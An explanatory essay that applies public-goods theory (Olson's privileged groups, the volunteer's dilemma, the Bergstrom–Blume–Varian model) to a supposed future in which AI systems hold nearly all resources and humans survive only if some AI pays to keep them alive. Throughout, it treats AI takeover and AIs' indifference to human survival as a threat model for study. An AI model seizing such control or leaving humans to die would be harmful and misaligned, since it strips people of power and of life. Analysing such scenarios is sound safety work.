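# Privileged groups and whether the most powerful AI's concern settles humanity's fate

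## The question and the terms needed to answer it

If AI systems come to control most of the world's resources, human survival may depend on whether those systems want humans to survive. Some researchers find it reassuring that a little concern would be enough, since keeping people alive would take only a small share of the systems' resources. That argument depends on one AI's motives if a single AI is in charge. If there are many, there is also a risk that several want humans to live but each leaves the others to provide the resources.

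Economists studied this difficulty as a problem of public goods long before anyone connected it to AI. In 1965 Mancur Olson pointed out that some groups escape it because one member wants the shared good enough to pay for all of it. He called such groups privileged. Applied to AI, the idea suggests that humanity's fate depends mainly on how much the most powerful AI cares.

### The situation

Suppose several AI actors hold nearly all the land, energy, machinery and computing power. An actor may be one system or many copies that share the same goals and decide as one. The dominant AI is the actor with the largest share. Humans have nothing to sell that the AIs cannot make more cheaply, and they cannot defend themselves. Some of the AIs slightly prefer that humans go on living, and the rest are indifferent.

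Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a reason to take this helplessness seriously. In Mohseni's model humans have leverage over an AI in two cases: the AI depends on something they supply, or they can impose costs on it that are large relative to what it can produce. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage fade as AI becomes more capable, and defends the assumption without deriving it from the model. Machines take over the work that humans did, and a given amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of a growing output. Once both kinds are gone, humans stay as well off as they were before AI only if the AI cares about them. The AI's payoff in the model is

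(1 − α) × (output toward its own goal) + α × (human payoff),

where α, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree of its care. An AI with α = 0 gives humans resources only in exchange for something, and helpless humans have nothing to exchange.

Keeping humans alive might take less concern than keeping them as well off as before. Mohseni notes that the value of α depends on the units used to measure the two payoffs. A share of spending doesn't depend on those units, so it is a more convenient measure of concern. An AI's care weight is the share of its resources that it would spend on keeping humans alive if no one else spent anything. The condition that no one else spends is important because an AI can spend a very different amount when others are also spending.

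### Public goods, free riding and equilibrium

Economists usually define a public good as something that nobody can exclude others from and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives this definition and the example of two neighbours, Bob and Sally, on an unlit street. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop Sally from benefiting, and her use of the light leaves no less for him. Once a public good exists, then, everyone who values it enjoys it, whether or not they paid for it. Its supplier need not be a government.

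Suppose the lamp costs 150 and each neighbour would pay at most 100 for it. (These figures come from the encyclopedia, which uses them for a radio station.) Together the two neighbours value the lamp at 200, so both would gain by splitting the bill. But each has to decide whether to pay, and a neighbour who pays will owe 75 if the other pays too and the full 150 otherwise.

| | Sally pays | Sally does not pay |
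|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | Bob +25, Sally +25 | Bob −50, Sally +100 |
| Bob does not pay | Bob +100, Sally −50 | Bob 0, Sally 0 |

Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gets 100 instead of 25, and if she does not, he gets nothing instead of losing 50. Sally faces the same payoffs, so neither pays and the street stays dark, although both would prefer to share the cost and have the lamp. Free riding means paying nothing for a public good one values because others will pay for it. The dark street is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice.

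Nobody in the example gets a free ride, because there is no lamp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates two forms of the problem. Either the group fails to produce the good at all, or some members produce it while others enjoy it without contributing. For humans living among AIs, the first would mean extinction. In the second case they would survive, and the complaint would be about how the AIs had divided the burden.

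Which of these happens depends on the payoffs. If the lamp is worth 200 to Bob instead of 100, he buys it by himself and gains 50, while Sally benefits without paying. Bob and Sally are then a privileged group in Olson's sense. If the lamp is worth 200 to Sally as well, the game has two equilibria of this kind, one in which Bob pays and one in which Sally does. Each would buy the lamp if the other refused but would prefer the other to buy it, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine which of them pays.

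A more general result also gives reason for caution about using equilibrium as a forecast. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proved that no adjustment process meeting a minimal set of requirements will bring players to a Nash equilibrium in every game. The paper describes Nash equilibrium as an incomplete account of how agents may behave in the long run. Equilibrium is still a sensible starting point, because in any other arrangement at least one actor has a reason to change what it does.

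The number of actors also matters. David Hume wrote around 1740 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. He thought a thousand neighbours could not, because the scheme would be hard to organise and each "would lay the whole burden on others". Three AI actors might resemble the two neighbours, while a million separate ones look more like the thousand.

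### Why human survival is a public good among AIs

An AI that cares whether humans survive can "enjoy" their survival, even though it gets nothing like the light that a street lamp gives its buyer. Milton Friedman described a parallel case in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Explaining why private charity may fall short, he wrote of poverty: "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation". The benefit is relief from the distress of seeing poverty. Friedman concluded that many people might be willing to give if everyone else did, but not without that assurance.

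An AI that wants humans to exist is in the same position. If another AI sets aside the land and energy that humans need, the first AI gets what it wanted and keeps its own resources. Its benefit takes nothing from other AIs that want the same thing, and nobody can deny it that benefit for not contributing. AIs do compete for land and energy, but those are the resources used to provide the good, which is human survival. Mohseni also classifies care for humans as a public good among AIs that all care somewhat, since each prefers that another give.

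The argument requires the AIs to care about the outcome but not about who brings it about. An AI might also get satisfaction from the act of helping, apart from what the help achieves. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, calls this motive a warm glow in human donors. It would weaken an AI's incentive to free ride, because the AI would not get the glow from another's contribution. Andreoni concludes that when donors have this motive, other people's gifts only partly displace their own.

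The set-up also makes a substantial and less obvious assumption, that the AIs all want the same thing, living humans in something like their present form. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superhuman AI built with present methods would very probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they argue that slight concern could take many strange forms. One AI might keep humans only after editing them to its taste. Another might digitise everyone's brain and leave the copies to themselves in a simulation. If they are right about this variety, money spent by one "caring" AI may buy nothing that another values. Two such AIs would share no public good, so neither could free ride on the other, and each would have to pay for its own version or go without.

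People value some public goods without benefiting from them personally. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called these moral public goods and illustrated the idea in *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) with nobles who care very little about the poor. No single noble gains enough from giving to make it worthwhile, yet all of them may prefer a heavy tax on nobles, because each then pays only their own share and sees the combined effect of everyone's payment.

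*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, has since extended the idea to a future shaped by advanced AI. It describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Per unit of resources, each owner values the shared good a thousandth as much as the simulations. Acting separately, they all simulate themselves. If they all switched to the shared good, each would get a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, a thousandfold gain by their own standards. Each would do slightly better still by being the only one not to switch. Forethought adds that such goods are entirely non-excludable, since everyone who wants the good benefits once it exists.

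Human survival among AIs belongs in this class almost by definition, because the humans in question have nothing to offer in return. If an AI still needed human labour, it would have an ordinary commercial reason to keep people alive, and that would be a different question.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that the most powerful AI's concern settles humanity's fate can mean several things. On one reading, the dominant AI is the only one that contributes, and all the others free ride. A contribution from even one smaller AI would be a counterexample.

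The claim can also be that provision, the total that all actors spend on the public good, depends only on the dominant AI's concern. To test this, one would hold the dominant AI fixed, change the others' care weights, and see whether provision changes. Changes in who owns what are a related matter, and a theorem known as the neutrality result covers some of them. Humans survive only if provision reaches some minimum, and spending above it buys more people or better lives, so the smaller AIs' concern could change provision and how well humans live without affecting whether they survive.

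On the reading that matters most to humans, they die out if the dominant AI does not care about them. This does not follow from the claim about who pays. Suppose again that Bob and Sally each value the lamp at 200 and that Bob has been paying for it. If Bob stops caring about the lamp, Sally will buy it, because it costs only 150. If she valued it at only 100, she would not buy it and the street would go dark. Bob was the sole payer in both cases. What happens without him depends on how much Sally values the lamp, which nobody could have inferred from her payments while he was paying.

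The AI that owns the most is not always the one willing to spend the most on humans. Suppose the AIs together own a trillion units of resources. One owns 60 percent and has a care weight of one in a million, so it would spend 600,000 units on humans if it had to act alone. Another owns 1 percent and has a care weight of one in a thousand, so it would spend 10 million. If human survival takes 5 million units, the smaller AI would save humanity by itself and the dominant AI would not.

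Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something like this in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, also on If Anyone Builds It. If people knew how to make one AI in ten good, they write, humanity might get a tenth of the universe, provided the good AIs made a deal on humanity's behalf. They do not think anyone is close to knowing how. They doubt that any AI would care in the right way, so their pessimism does not depend on which AI ends up largest.

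### Two senses of "most powerful"

So far "most powerful" has meant having the most resources. In that sense, the smaller AIs can still spend their own resources as they like, and if the most powerful AI is indifferent, it merely contributes nothing to the public good. Every actor's holdings are similarly secure in the economic models of voluntary contributions.

An AI might instead be most powerful because it can overrule the others by seizing what they own or destroying what they are trying to protect. It could do this without being the richest if, for example, it had a third of all resources and a decisive military advantage. If such an AI wanted the land and energy that sustain humans, the others' willingness to pay might not save humans unless they could buy it off. Human survival would then require its consent as well as somebody's money, which makes the claim that humans die out without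 its concern much easier to believe.

The power to overrule could also work in humanity's favour. Governments pay for public goods by taxing people who would otherwise free ride, and Forethought considers this the best method now available for funding moral public goods. A dominant AI that cared about humans and could compel the other AIs might similarly make every AI contribute. Its concern would then determine how much the AIs spent on humans, although the others would provide most of the resources.

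## Olson's privileged group: when one member pays for all

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people in a large group usually won't act together to further a shared interest unless someone compels them or rewards them separately for taking part. He wanted to correct the assumption, common across the social sciences, that they would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the work as the first book-length study of the free rider problem. Most of the book concerns unions, farm organisations and other groups with many members. The idea of the privileged group comes from a shorter discussion of small groups, which Olson included mainly for contrast.

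Olson was writing about groups that serve their members' own interests, mostly economic ones, and he thought the theory "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic organisations. An AI that wants humans to live but gets nothing from them in return is more like a donor than a farm lobby. But the algebra requires only that each member would give up some amount to have the good, whatever the reason.

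### The condition for one member to pay

Olson's example is a group of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. The rebate is a fixed amount per dollar of assessed value, so the owner of a large estate gains more from it than the owner of a cottage. Let V_g be the gain to the whole group, V_i the gain to member i, and C the total cost of getting the good. Member i's fraction of the gain is

F_i = V_i / V_g.

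A member who pays the full cost still gains if V_i > C. Dividing both sides by V_g gives Olson's form of the condition, F_i > C/V_g. He says that if it holds for even one member, there is a "presumption" that the group will get the good. The condition can hold because the good costs little compared with its value to the whole group, or because one member receives a large fraction of the benefit.

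Often the group can have more or less of the good, and each member then has to work out how much it would buy before it can tell whether buying is worthwhile. It should stop where its own gain from a further unit equals the cost of that unit. If T is the amount of the good, that point is where

F_i × (dV_g/dT) = dC/dT.

The member then compares its total gain at that point with the total cost. Both steps are necessary because the first unit of a public good tends to be the most expensive. Property owners, for example, must set up an organisation before they can lobby for any rebate.

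To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each unit of the good is worth 100 to a group of three, and T units cost 20 + 5T², where 20 is the startup cost.

| Member | Fraction of the gain | Units it would buy alone | Its gain | Total cost | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.6 | 6 | 360 | 200 | 160 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 3 | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Small | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 25 | −15 |

The large and middle members would each pay for the good alone. The small one would not, although it would buy a unit if there were no starting cost.

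### Why nobody else adds anything

Once the large member has bought its 6 units, the middle member has twice as much as it would have bought for itself, without paying anything. Nobody buys a seventh unit, because it would cost 65 and is worth only 60 to the large member, 30 to the middle member and even less to the small one. The three together would gain from having 10 units, but the large member ignores the 40 that each unit is worth to the other two.

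So the large member pays the whole cost and gets 60 percent of the benefit. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, but said he meant no moral judgment by the word. The large member is still better off by 160 than it would be without the good. If the large member lost interest, the middle member would buy 3 units, so provision would fall by half.

The large member might try to make the others contribute by threatening to buy less. Olson doubted that they would believe the threat, because the member with the biggest stake loses most when there is less of the good. A small member will also never agree to pay more than the good is worth to it, which may be too little to make bargaining worth the trouble. Olson therefore thought bargaining would usually have about the same result as independent action.

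In footnote 46, Olson takes back part of this, calling the case in his main text "much too simple". There he assumes that members simply compare a money cost with a money return. More commonly, they weigh the good against other things they want, and how they do that depends on how much they have left. A large member that has already spent heavily will be more reluctant to spend the rest. Members who got the good free are in effect richer, and if people want more of the good as they grow richer, these members may buy some themselves. Olson concedes that these income effects tend to keep the largest member from bearing the whole burden. He credits the economist Richard Zeckhauser with pointing out their importance.

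The concession limits how far his argument applies to AIs. If income effects are strong, several AIs may contribute at once, each giving an amount that depends on what the others give. An AI that values every extra unit of resources as much as the last has no income effects, so the simple case describes it well.

### Which AI counts as the largest

The "largest" member in this theory is the one with the largest F_i, meaning the one that gains most from the good. Among property owners, this is also the one who owns the most property, because the rebate is proportional to what they own. Among AIs, the one that gains most may not be the richest.

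In the earlier example, human survival cost 5 million units. The dominant AI would give up 600,000 units for humans, and a much smaller AI would give up 10 million, so C/V_g is about 0.47. The two AIs form a privileged group because the smaller AI's F_i, about 0.94, exceeds that ratio. The dominant AI's F_i is only about 0.06. Olson's argument therefore doesn't support the claim that the dominant AI's concern is decisive unless that AI is also willing to give up the most.

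### Human survival as an all-or-nothing good

Suppose that humans survive if the AIs spend at least C on them and die out otherwise, and that spending more than C achieves nothing further. V_i is the most that AI i would give up for human survival.

If one hundred AIs each value human survival at V = 0.05C, together they value it at 5C, five times its cost. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 0.01C and have a net gain of 0.04C. But each AI's fraction of the total gain is 0.01, and the condition requires a fraction greater than C/V_g, which is 0.2. No AI will pay C for something worth 0.05C to it, so if they act separately, humans die out.

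If a single AI has V = 5C, the total concern is the same as before, but that AI pays C and humans live.

In between, the group is privileged if any one AI accounts for more than a fifth of the total concern. Suppose 21 of the hundred AIs merged into one actor with their combined resources and the same care weight. It would value human survival at 1.05C and provide it alone, while the other 79 would free ride. This fits Olson's view that groups with very unequal stakes are the most likely to get the good. Merging helps humans here because it combines the AIs' concern as well as their resources. If an indifferent AI instead seized everything that 90 of the hundred owned, the remaining ten would together value human survival at 0.5C, and even a perfect agreement among them could not secure it.

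An agreement could save humans in the original case. If each of the hundred AIs contributes exactly 0.01C, one that withdraws saves 0.01C but loses a benefit worth 0.05C to it, because the total then falls short of C. Equal sharing is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, since a lone contribution of 0.01C would be wasted. The difficulty is moving from the second equilibrium to the first. Olson considered a scheme in which the good goes ahead only if every member pledges to contribute, and objected that each member could then hold out for a bribe. If the scheme can go ahead without some of the members, each has a reason to stay out.

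Olson classified groups by how much organisation they need:

- In a *privileged* group at least one member would pay the full cost alone. The group may get the good without any agreement.
- In an *intermediate* group no member would pay alone, but there are few enough members for someone to notice whether another is contributing. The group may or may not get the good, and it can't do so without some coordination.
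- In a *latent* group one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to any other member. Nobody reacts if it stops paying, so it has no reason to start.

The hundred AIs would be an intermediate group if they could tell who had paid. A million AIs with the same total concern would each value survival at five millionths of C, and they would probably be latent. Olson thought a latent group would act only under "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether the individual contributes. For instance, AIs might refuse to trade with any AI that had not paid. A large number of AIs might behave more like an intermediate group if they could inspect each other's accounts, because they could then see who had paid. Agreements among a million parties would still be hard to arrange.

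### When several AIs would each pay alone

Even a privileged group can fail to act. In another footnote, Olson imagines a group in which every member would gain by paying the full cost, but each refuses because it mistakenly expects someone else to pay. He thought it unlikely that they would all keep making this mistake forever. Owners who fail to get a tax rebate this year can lobby again next year, but if AIs hold back until humans are dead, they may be unable to correct the mistake.

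The sociologist Andreas Diekmann studied such situations as a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Each player decides, without knowing what the others have decided, whether to pay the full cost of a good that everyone will enjoy. One payment is enough, and any more are wasted. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann 1993) extends the game to players who differ in how much they value the good or in what it costs them to supply it. One application it gives is a privileged group in which two or more members would each pay.

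Suppose keeping humans alive costs 1, and that AI A values it at 10 and AI B at 2.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A 9, B 1 | A 9, B 2 |
| A does not pay | A 10, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

As with Bob and Sally when the lamp was worth 200 to each, there is one equilibrium in which only A contributes and another in which only B does, even though B cares much less. If only B is contributing, refusing would lower B's payoff from 1 to 0, and joining in would lower A's from 10 to 9. In general, there is one such equilibrium for every AI whose V exceeds the cost, including the one that cares least.

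When B pays, the large member exploits the small one. This is harder to sustain when the amount of the good can vary. In the earlier example, if the middle member had bought its 3 units first, the large member would still have wanted more and bought them. Once B has bought an all-or-nothing good, however, A has no reason to spend anything, and B may have to pay the full cost.

There is a third equilibrium, in which both AIs leave the decision partly to chance. An AI will do that only if paying and not paying are worth the same to it. A gets 9 for certain by paying. By not paying it gets 10 if B pays and nothing otherwise, so if p_B is the probability that B pays, A is indifferent when

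9 = 10 × p_B, which gives p_B = 0.9.

B gets 1 for certain by paying, and by not paying it gets 2 if A pays. B is indifferent when

1 = 2 × p_A, which gives p_A = 0.5.

So A, which cares five times as much, volunteers with probability 0.5, and B volunteers with probability 0.9. The chance that neither volunteers is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. The chance that both volunteer, which wastes one contribution, is 0.45.

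This odd result arises because each AI's probability of paying has to keep the other AI indifferent between paying and not paying. In the two-player game, the probability that one AI does not pay equals the cost divided by what survival is worth to the other. If A came to value human survival at 100, A would still pay half the time, but B would pay 99 percent of the time, and the risk of extinction would fall to 0.005. If A instead stopped caring, B could no longer hope for a free ride and would pay for certain, so humans would be safer than when both AIs cared.

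Diekmann doubted that people would behave this way. In his example, bystanders watch someone drown and only one of them can swim, yet the mixed equilibrium implies that the non-swimmers are more likely than the swimmer to jump in. The two AIs also have little reason to favour this equilibrium. It gives A an expected 9 and B an expected 1, which each could get by simply paying. If A alone pays, A still gets 9 and B gets 2. If B alone pays, B still gets 1 and A gets 10.

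Two theories of how players choose among equilibria predict that A will pay. Thomas Schelling argued that people coordinate on a solution that stands out, and Diekmann takes this to mean that everyone will expect the strongest player to act. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory compares how risky the equilibria are. A should leave the bill to B only if it is more than 90 percent sure that B will pay, whereas B needs to be only 50 percent sure that A will. So when neither knows what the other will do, A has more reason to pay. The results of Diekmann's two-player experiments with students fitted these theories better than they fitted the mixed equilibrium. Both theories assume that the players know who has the most at stake, but AIs might not know this about each other.

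### Whether the number of AIs matters

Olson concluded that the larger a group is, "the less it will further its common interests". Much of the theoretical criticism of his work concerns this claim, and only some of it applies to the largest member.

Suppose an AI values human survival at 5C, and a thousand others appear that also want humans to live. The first AI's fraction of the total gain, F_i, falls because V_g is now larger. But C/V_g falls in the same proportion, so F_i still exceeds it, and the first AI can still get something it values at 5C for C. Olson acknowledged that a large group could get a little of a good in this way, but dismissed the case as "empirically trivial" because he expected that the goods large groups want would cost too much for any one member. Human survival could well be an exception, because its cost depends on how many humans there are and what they need,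 and does not rise with the number of AIs that care about them.

The political scientist John Chamberlin challenged the group-size claim more generally in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974). He showed that when newcomers can enjoy a good without reducing anyone else's benefit, a larger group provides more of it in total. He and Olson disagree partly because Olson's main text leaves out income effects. Without them, a member cuts its own contribution by one unit for every unit that others give, so extra contributors add nothing to the total.

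Chamberlin also remarks that group size does not determine whether members acting separately can overcome a fixed cost. This is the more important point for human survival. A hundred AIs with V = 0.05C each fail when they act separately, and so would ten or a thousand. The number of AIs does matter if it grows because a large AI has split. An AI with V = 5C would pay for human survival, but if it split into ten independent actors with equal resources and the same care weight, each would have V = 0.5C and none would pay.

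Another well-known critique, Esteban and Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), models groups that compete for a prize. Larger groups are more likely to win if the burden of each extra unit of effort rises quickly enough, even when the members must divide the prize among themselves. But the members of each group are identical, and the paper explicitly excludes anyone willing to supply the whole contribution alone, so its result is not evidence for or against a dominant AI that would do so.

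In the volunteer's dilemma, having more AIs can make human survival less likely, even when every AI is willing to secure it. Suppose there are N identical AIs, each valuing human survival at 10 times what it would give up to secure it, and all randomise in the same way. By Diekmann's formula, the probability that a given AI does not volunteer is 0.1 raised to the power 1/(N − 1). The chance that nobody volunteers is 1 percent with two AIs and about 8 percent with ten. It approaches 10 percent as the number grows, because each AI relies more on the others.

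## The Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model: who contributes and how much

Income effects, which Olson discussed only in a footnote, allow several actors to contribute at once. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian modeled this case in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Economists have since applied their model widely, to subjects ranging from military alliances to open-source software (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, 2020).

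Bergstrom, Blume and Varian had people, charities and governments in mind. Applying their model to AIs is an extrapolation, and the examples use invented holdings and care weights for the AIs.

### How an actor divides its resources

Suppose actor i owns w_i units of resources. It spends x_i on its own goals and gives g_i to the public good, so x_i + g_i = w_i. Provision G is the sum of all gifts. The actor cares about x_i and G, and a unit of G is worth the same to it no matter who gave it. It treats the others' gifts as fixed and chooses its own, which can't be less than zero because no actor can take back what another has given.

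The others' gifts work like extra income that the actor must spend on the public good. If it owns 100 units and the others have given 10, it has the same options as an actor that owns 110 and must put at least 10 into the good. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, call the 110 its "full income". The model's main assumption is that when full income rises by one unit, the actor wants to put part of that unit into the public good and keep part for its own goals. This assumption fails if an AI's values are linear, meaning that each extra unit spent on its own goals is worth as much to it as the last.

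A convenient example that satisfies it is

u_i = (1 − a_i) ln x_i + a_i ln G,

where u_i measures how well off the actor is and a_i is a number between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. An AI with these values wants provision to equal the fraction a_i of its full income. If the others together give R, its best gift is

g_i = a_i (w_i + R) − R = a_i w_i − (1 − a_i) R,

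or nothing if that is negative. When nobody else gives, R is zero and the AI gives a_i w_i, so a_i is its care weight.

The AI cuts its own gift by 1 − a_i units for each unit that others give. Economists call this crowding out, and with a care weight of 0.01 the cut is 0.99 units. An AI with that care weight and 900 units gives 9 if others give nothing, about 5 if they give 4, and nothing once they give 9.09. Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, call 9.09 the actor's free-rider-inducing supply, the amount others must provide before it stops contributing. Setting g_i to zero in the formula shows that this supply equals a_i w_i / (1 − a_i).

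Because ln G falls without limit as G approaches zero, an AI with any concern at all will give something if nobody else does. Extinction therefore can't happen in this example unless every AI is indifferent. The example is useful for working out how much the AIs spend, but not whether that is enough to keep humans alive.

### Why there is only one equilibrium

This model has exactly one equilibrium, whereas an all-or-nothing good could have several, each with a different AI providing it. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved in 1986 that an equilibrium exists and that both provision and the set of contributors are unique. Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser independently pointed out that the uniqueness theorem was right but its proof was not. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian said they preferred to think of the original proof as "unduly opaque rather than wrong", and supplied a better one in *Uniqueness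 of Nash equilibrium in private provision of public goods* (1992).

Cornes and Hartley found a simpler argument. How much a contributor wants to spend on its own goals depends only on its tastes and on total provision. In the logarithmic example it wants

x_i = G × (1 − a_i) / a_i,

which for a care weight of 0.01 is 99 units for itself per unit of G. For any total G, one can therefore calculate what each actor must be giving if it is content with that total. The answer is w_i − 99G, or zero if that is negative. A higher total means a smaller gift from every contributor. A total is an equilibrium only if the gifts calculated in this way add up to it. Since their sum falls as G rises, the two can match only once.

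Suppose four AIs own 900, 50, 30 and 20 units, and each has a care weight of 0.01. If the total contribution G were 5, the dominant AI would give 900 − 99 × 5 = 405, far more than 5. If G were 9.05, it would give only about 4, which is too little. The equilibrium is G = 9, where the dominant AI gives all 9 units and the other three give nothing because each owns far less than 99 × 9 = 891.

### Finding the contributors

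Finding who contributes and how much is easy with only four AIs and identical care weights, but it can be laborious with many actors who differ in both wealth and taste. Andreoni and McGuire describe the general procedure in the 1986 paper as trial and error, in which one guesses a set of contributors, solves for provision, checks whether anyone would rather give a different amount, and guesses again if so. The number of possible sets grows from 15 with four actors to more than a trillion with forty.

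Andreoni and McGuire replaced the guessing with a ranking:

1. Work out every actor's free-rider-inducing supply and list the actors from highest to lowest. The first on the list always contributes.
2. Take the next actor. Add up the resources of everyone down to and including it, and compare them with what that group would need to sustain provision equal to this actor's free-rider-inducing supply.
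3. If the group has less than it needs, the actor contributes, and step 2 applies to the next one. If the group has enough, this actor and everyone below it free ride.

The group needs enough to cover the provision plus whatever its members would want to spend on their own goals at that level of provision. One can identify the contributors without first solving for an equilibrium.

| AI's resources | Gift if alone | Free-rider-inducing supply |
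|---|---|---|
| 900 | 9 | 9.09 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

The AI with 900 units contributes. The test for the AI with 50 uses a provision of 0.51, the level at which each of the top two AIs would want 50 units for its own goals. Those goals and the provision would together take about 100.5 units. The two AIs own 950, so the AI with 50 gives nothing, and neither do the two below it.

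If the dominant AI becomes indifferent, it contributes nothing, and the AI with 50 units contributes 0.5. That is still enough to make the remaining two free ride, so total provision falls from 9 to 0.5, a drop of 94 percent. If humans needed 1 unit to survive, their survival would depend on the dominant AI's concern.

### Care times resources

The claim about the most powerful AI could mean that provision depends only on how much that AI cares. We can test this reading by keeping the dominant AI's care weight at 0.01 and raising the care weight of the AI with 50 units.

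| Care weight of the AI with 50 units | It gives | Dominant AI gives | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.167 (one sixth) | 4.76 | 4.29 | 9.05 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Raising the smaller AI's care weight has no effect until it reaches about 0.153. Between 0.153 and 0.182 both AIs contribute, but the dominant AI withdraws almost a unit for every unit the smaller one adds, so provision hardly changes. Above 0.182 the smaller AI is the only contributor. At 0.5 it gives half of what it owns, provision is 25, and humans would lose nothing if the dominant AI stopped caring.

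Two facts from Andreoni and McGuire's paper set limits on provision. First, adding actors to a group never lowers provision, so provision is at least as large as the biggest gift that any one AI would make alone, which is the highest value of a_i w_i. Second, an actor contributes only while provision is below its free-rider-inducing supply, so provision must be below the highest value of a_i w_i / (1 − a_i). If no AI's care weight exceeds 0.01, these limits are at most about 1 percent apart, so provision practically equals the largest product of care weight and resources.

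When care weights are small, then, the AI with the largest product matters most, and it need not be the largest AI. The dominant AI in the example owns 18 times as much as the next, so the next must care slightly more than 18 times as much to displace it. In the earlier example with a trillion units, the smaller AI had by far the larger product, so in this model it would be the only contributor.

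This shortcut can fail when care weights are large. Suppose the dominant AI shares the world with a small, almost selfless AI that owns 5 units and has a care weight of 0.99. The small AI's wealth times its care weight is only 4.95, compared with 9 for the dominant AI, but its free-rider-inducing supply is 495, so it gives 4.91 of its 5 units. The dominant AI responds by cutting its gift from 9 to 4.14, and total provision rises by only 0.05.

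Buchholz and Sandler (2016), in *The Exploitation Hypothesis in a Public Good Economy*, drew a similar lesson for Olson's claim that small members exploit large ones. If actors differ only in wealth, the rich contribute more, both in absolute terms and as a share of what they own. If they differ only in taste, those who want the good more contribute more, and if they differ only in how efficiently they can supply it, the more efficient contribute more. These tendencies can offset each other. In one of their examples, a rich actor owns twice as much as a poor one but has a weaker taste for the good, and each gives a quarter of its resources.

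Differences in cost among AIs could be important. An AI that already runs the farms and power stations humans depend on might keep people alive for much less than a richer AI could. In the logarithmic example, the comparison between AIs depends on care times resources divided by the cost of a unit of the good. If the AI with 50 units had the same care weight as the dominant AI but could provide for humans at a twentieth of the cost, it would spend half a unit of its resources and supply 10 units of the good, more than the 9.09 at which the dominant AI stops giving.

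### The neutrality result

So far only the AIs' concern has changed, but the model also covers changes in who owns what. Moving income towards more generous people does not increase spending on a public good if everyone involved was already contributing and the losers' gifts were large enough to absorb their losses. Warr (1983) proved this in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, contrary to what economists had assumed. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved a more general version, which, as Faias and colleagues explain, assumes only that each actor chooses the best option open to it.

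The proof uses the fact that a contributor's spending on its own goals depends only on its tastes and on G. Add up the budgets of all the contributors:

total resources of the contributors = total spending on their own goals + G.

Both terms on the right rise with G, so only one value of G fits a given total on the left. Moving resources from one contributor to another doesn't change that total, so G and each contributor's spending on its own goals stay the same. Each contributor therefore changes its gift by exactly the amount it gained or lost in the transfer.

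Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, explains it with an example of two people. If someone moves a dollar from my pocket to yours, I can get it back by giving a dollar less to the public good while you give a dollar more.

Suppose two AIs own 450 units each and both have a care weight of 0.01. Each keeps 99G for its own goals, so 900 = 198G + G, and provision G is about 4.52. Each gives about 2.26. If 2 units move from the second AI to the first, the first raises its gift to about 4.26 and the second cuts its gift to about 0.26. Provision is still about 4.52, and each AI still has about 447.74 units for its own goals.

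The AI that gained resources is no better off. *In praise of inequality* (de Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) points out that contributors with the same tastes always end up equally well off in this model, even if they start with different amounts of resources.

The same reasoning applies to taxes. If an authority took 2 units from each of the two AIs and spent them on humans, each would cut its voluntary gift from 2.26 to 0.26 and provision would stay at 4.52. If it took 5 units from each, provision would rise to 10, because neither AI could cut its gift by more than 2.26.

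### How little the neutrality result covers

Warr's condition that no one loses more than they were giving is easy to overlook when people give a lot. But if AIs give away half a percent of what they own, almost every change in the balance of power fails the condition, because at least one AI loses more than that.

| Resources of the two AIs | Gifts | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 450 and 450 | 2.26 and 2.26 | 4.52 |
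| 452 and 448 | 4.26 and 0.26 | 4.52 |
| 453 and 447 | 4.53 and 0 | 4.53 |
| 600 and 300 | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| 900 and 0 | 9 and 0 | 9 |

A transfer is neutral only if it is smaller than the loser's original gift, here 2.26 units, or a quarter of one percent of everything the two AIs own. Once the loser's gift reaches zero, any further loss comes out of spending on its own goals, while the gainer gives 1 percent of whatever it has.

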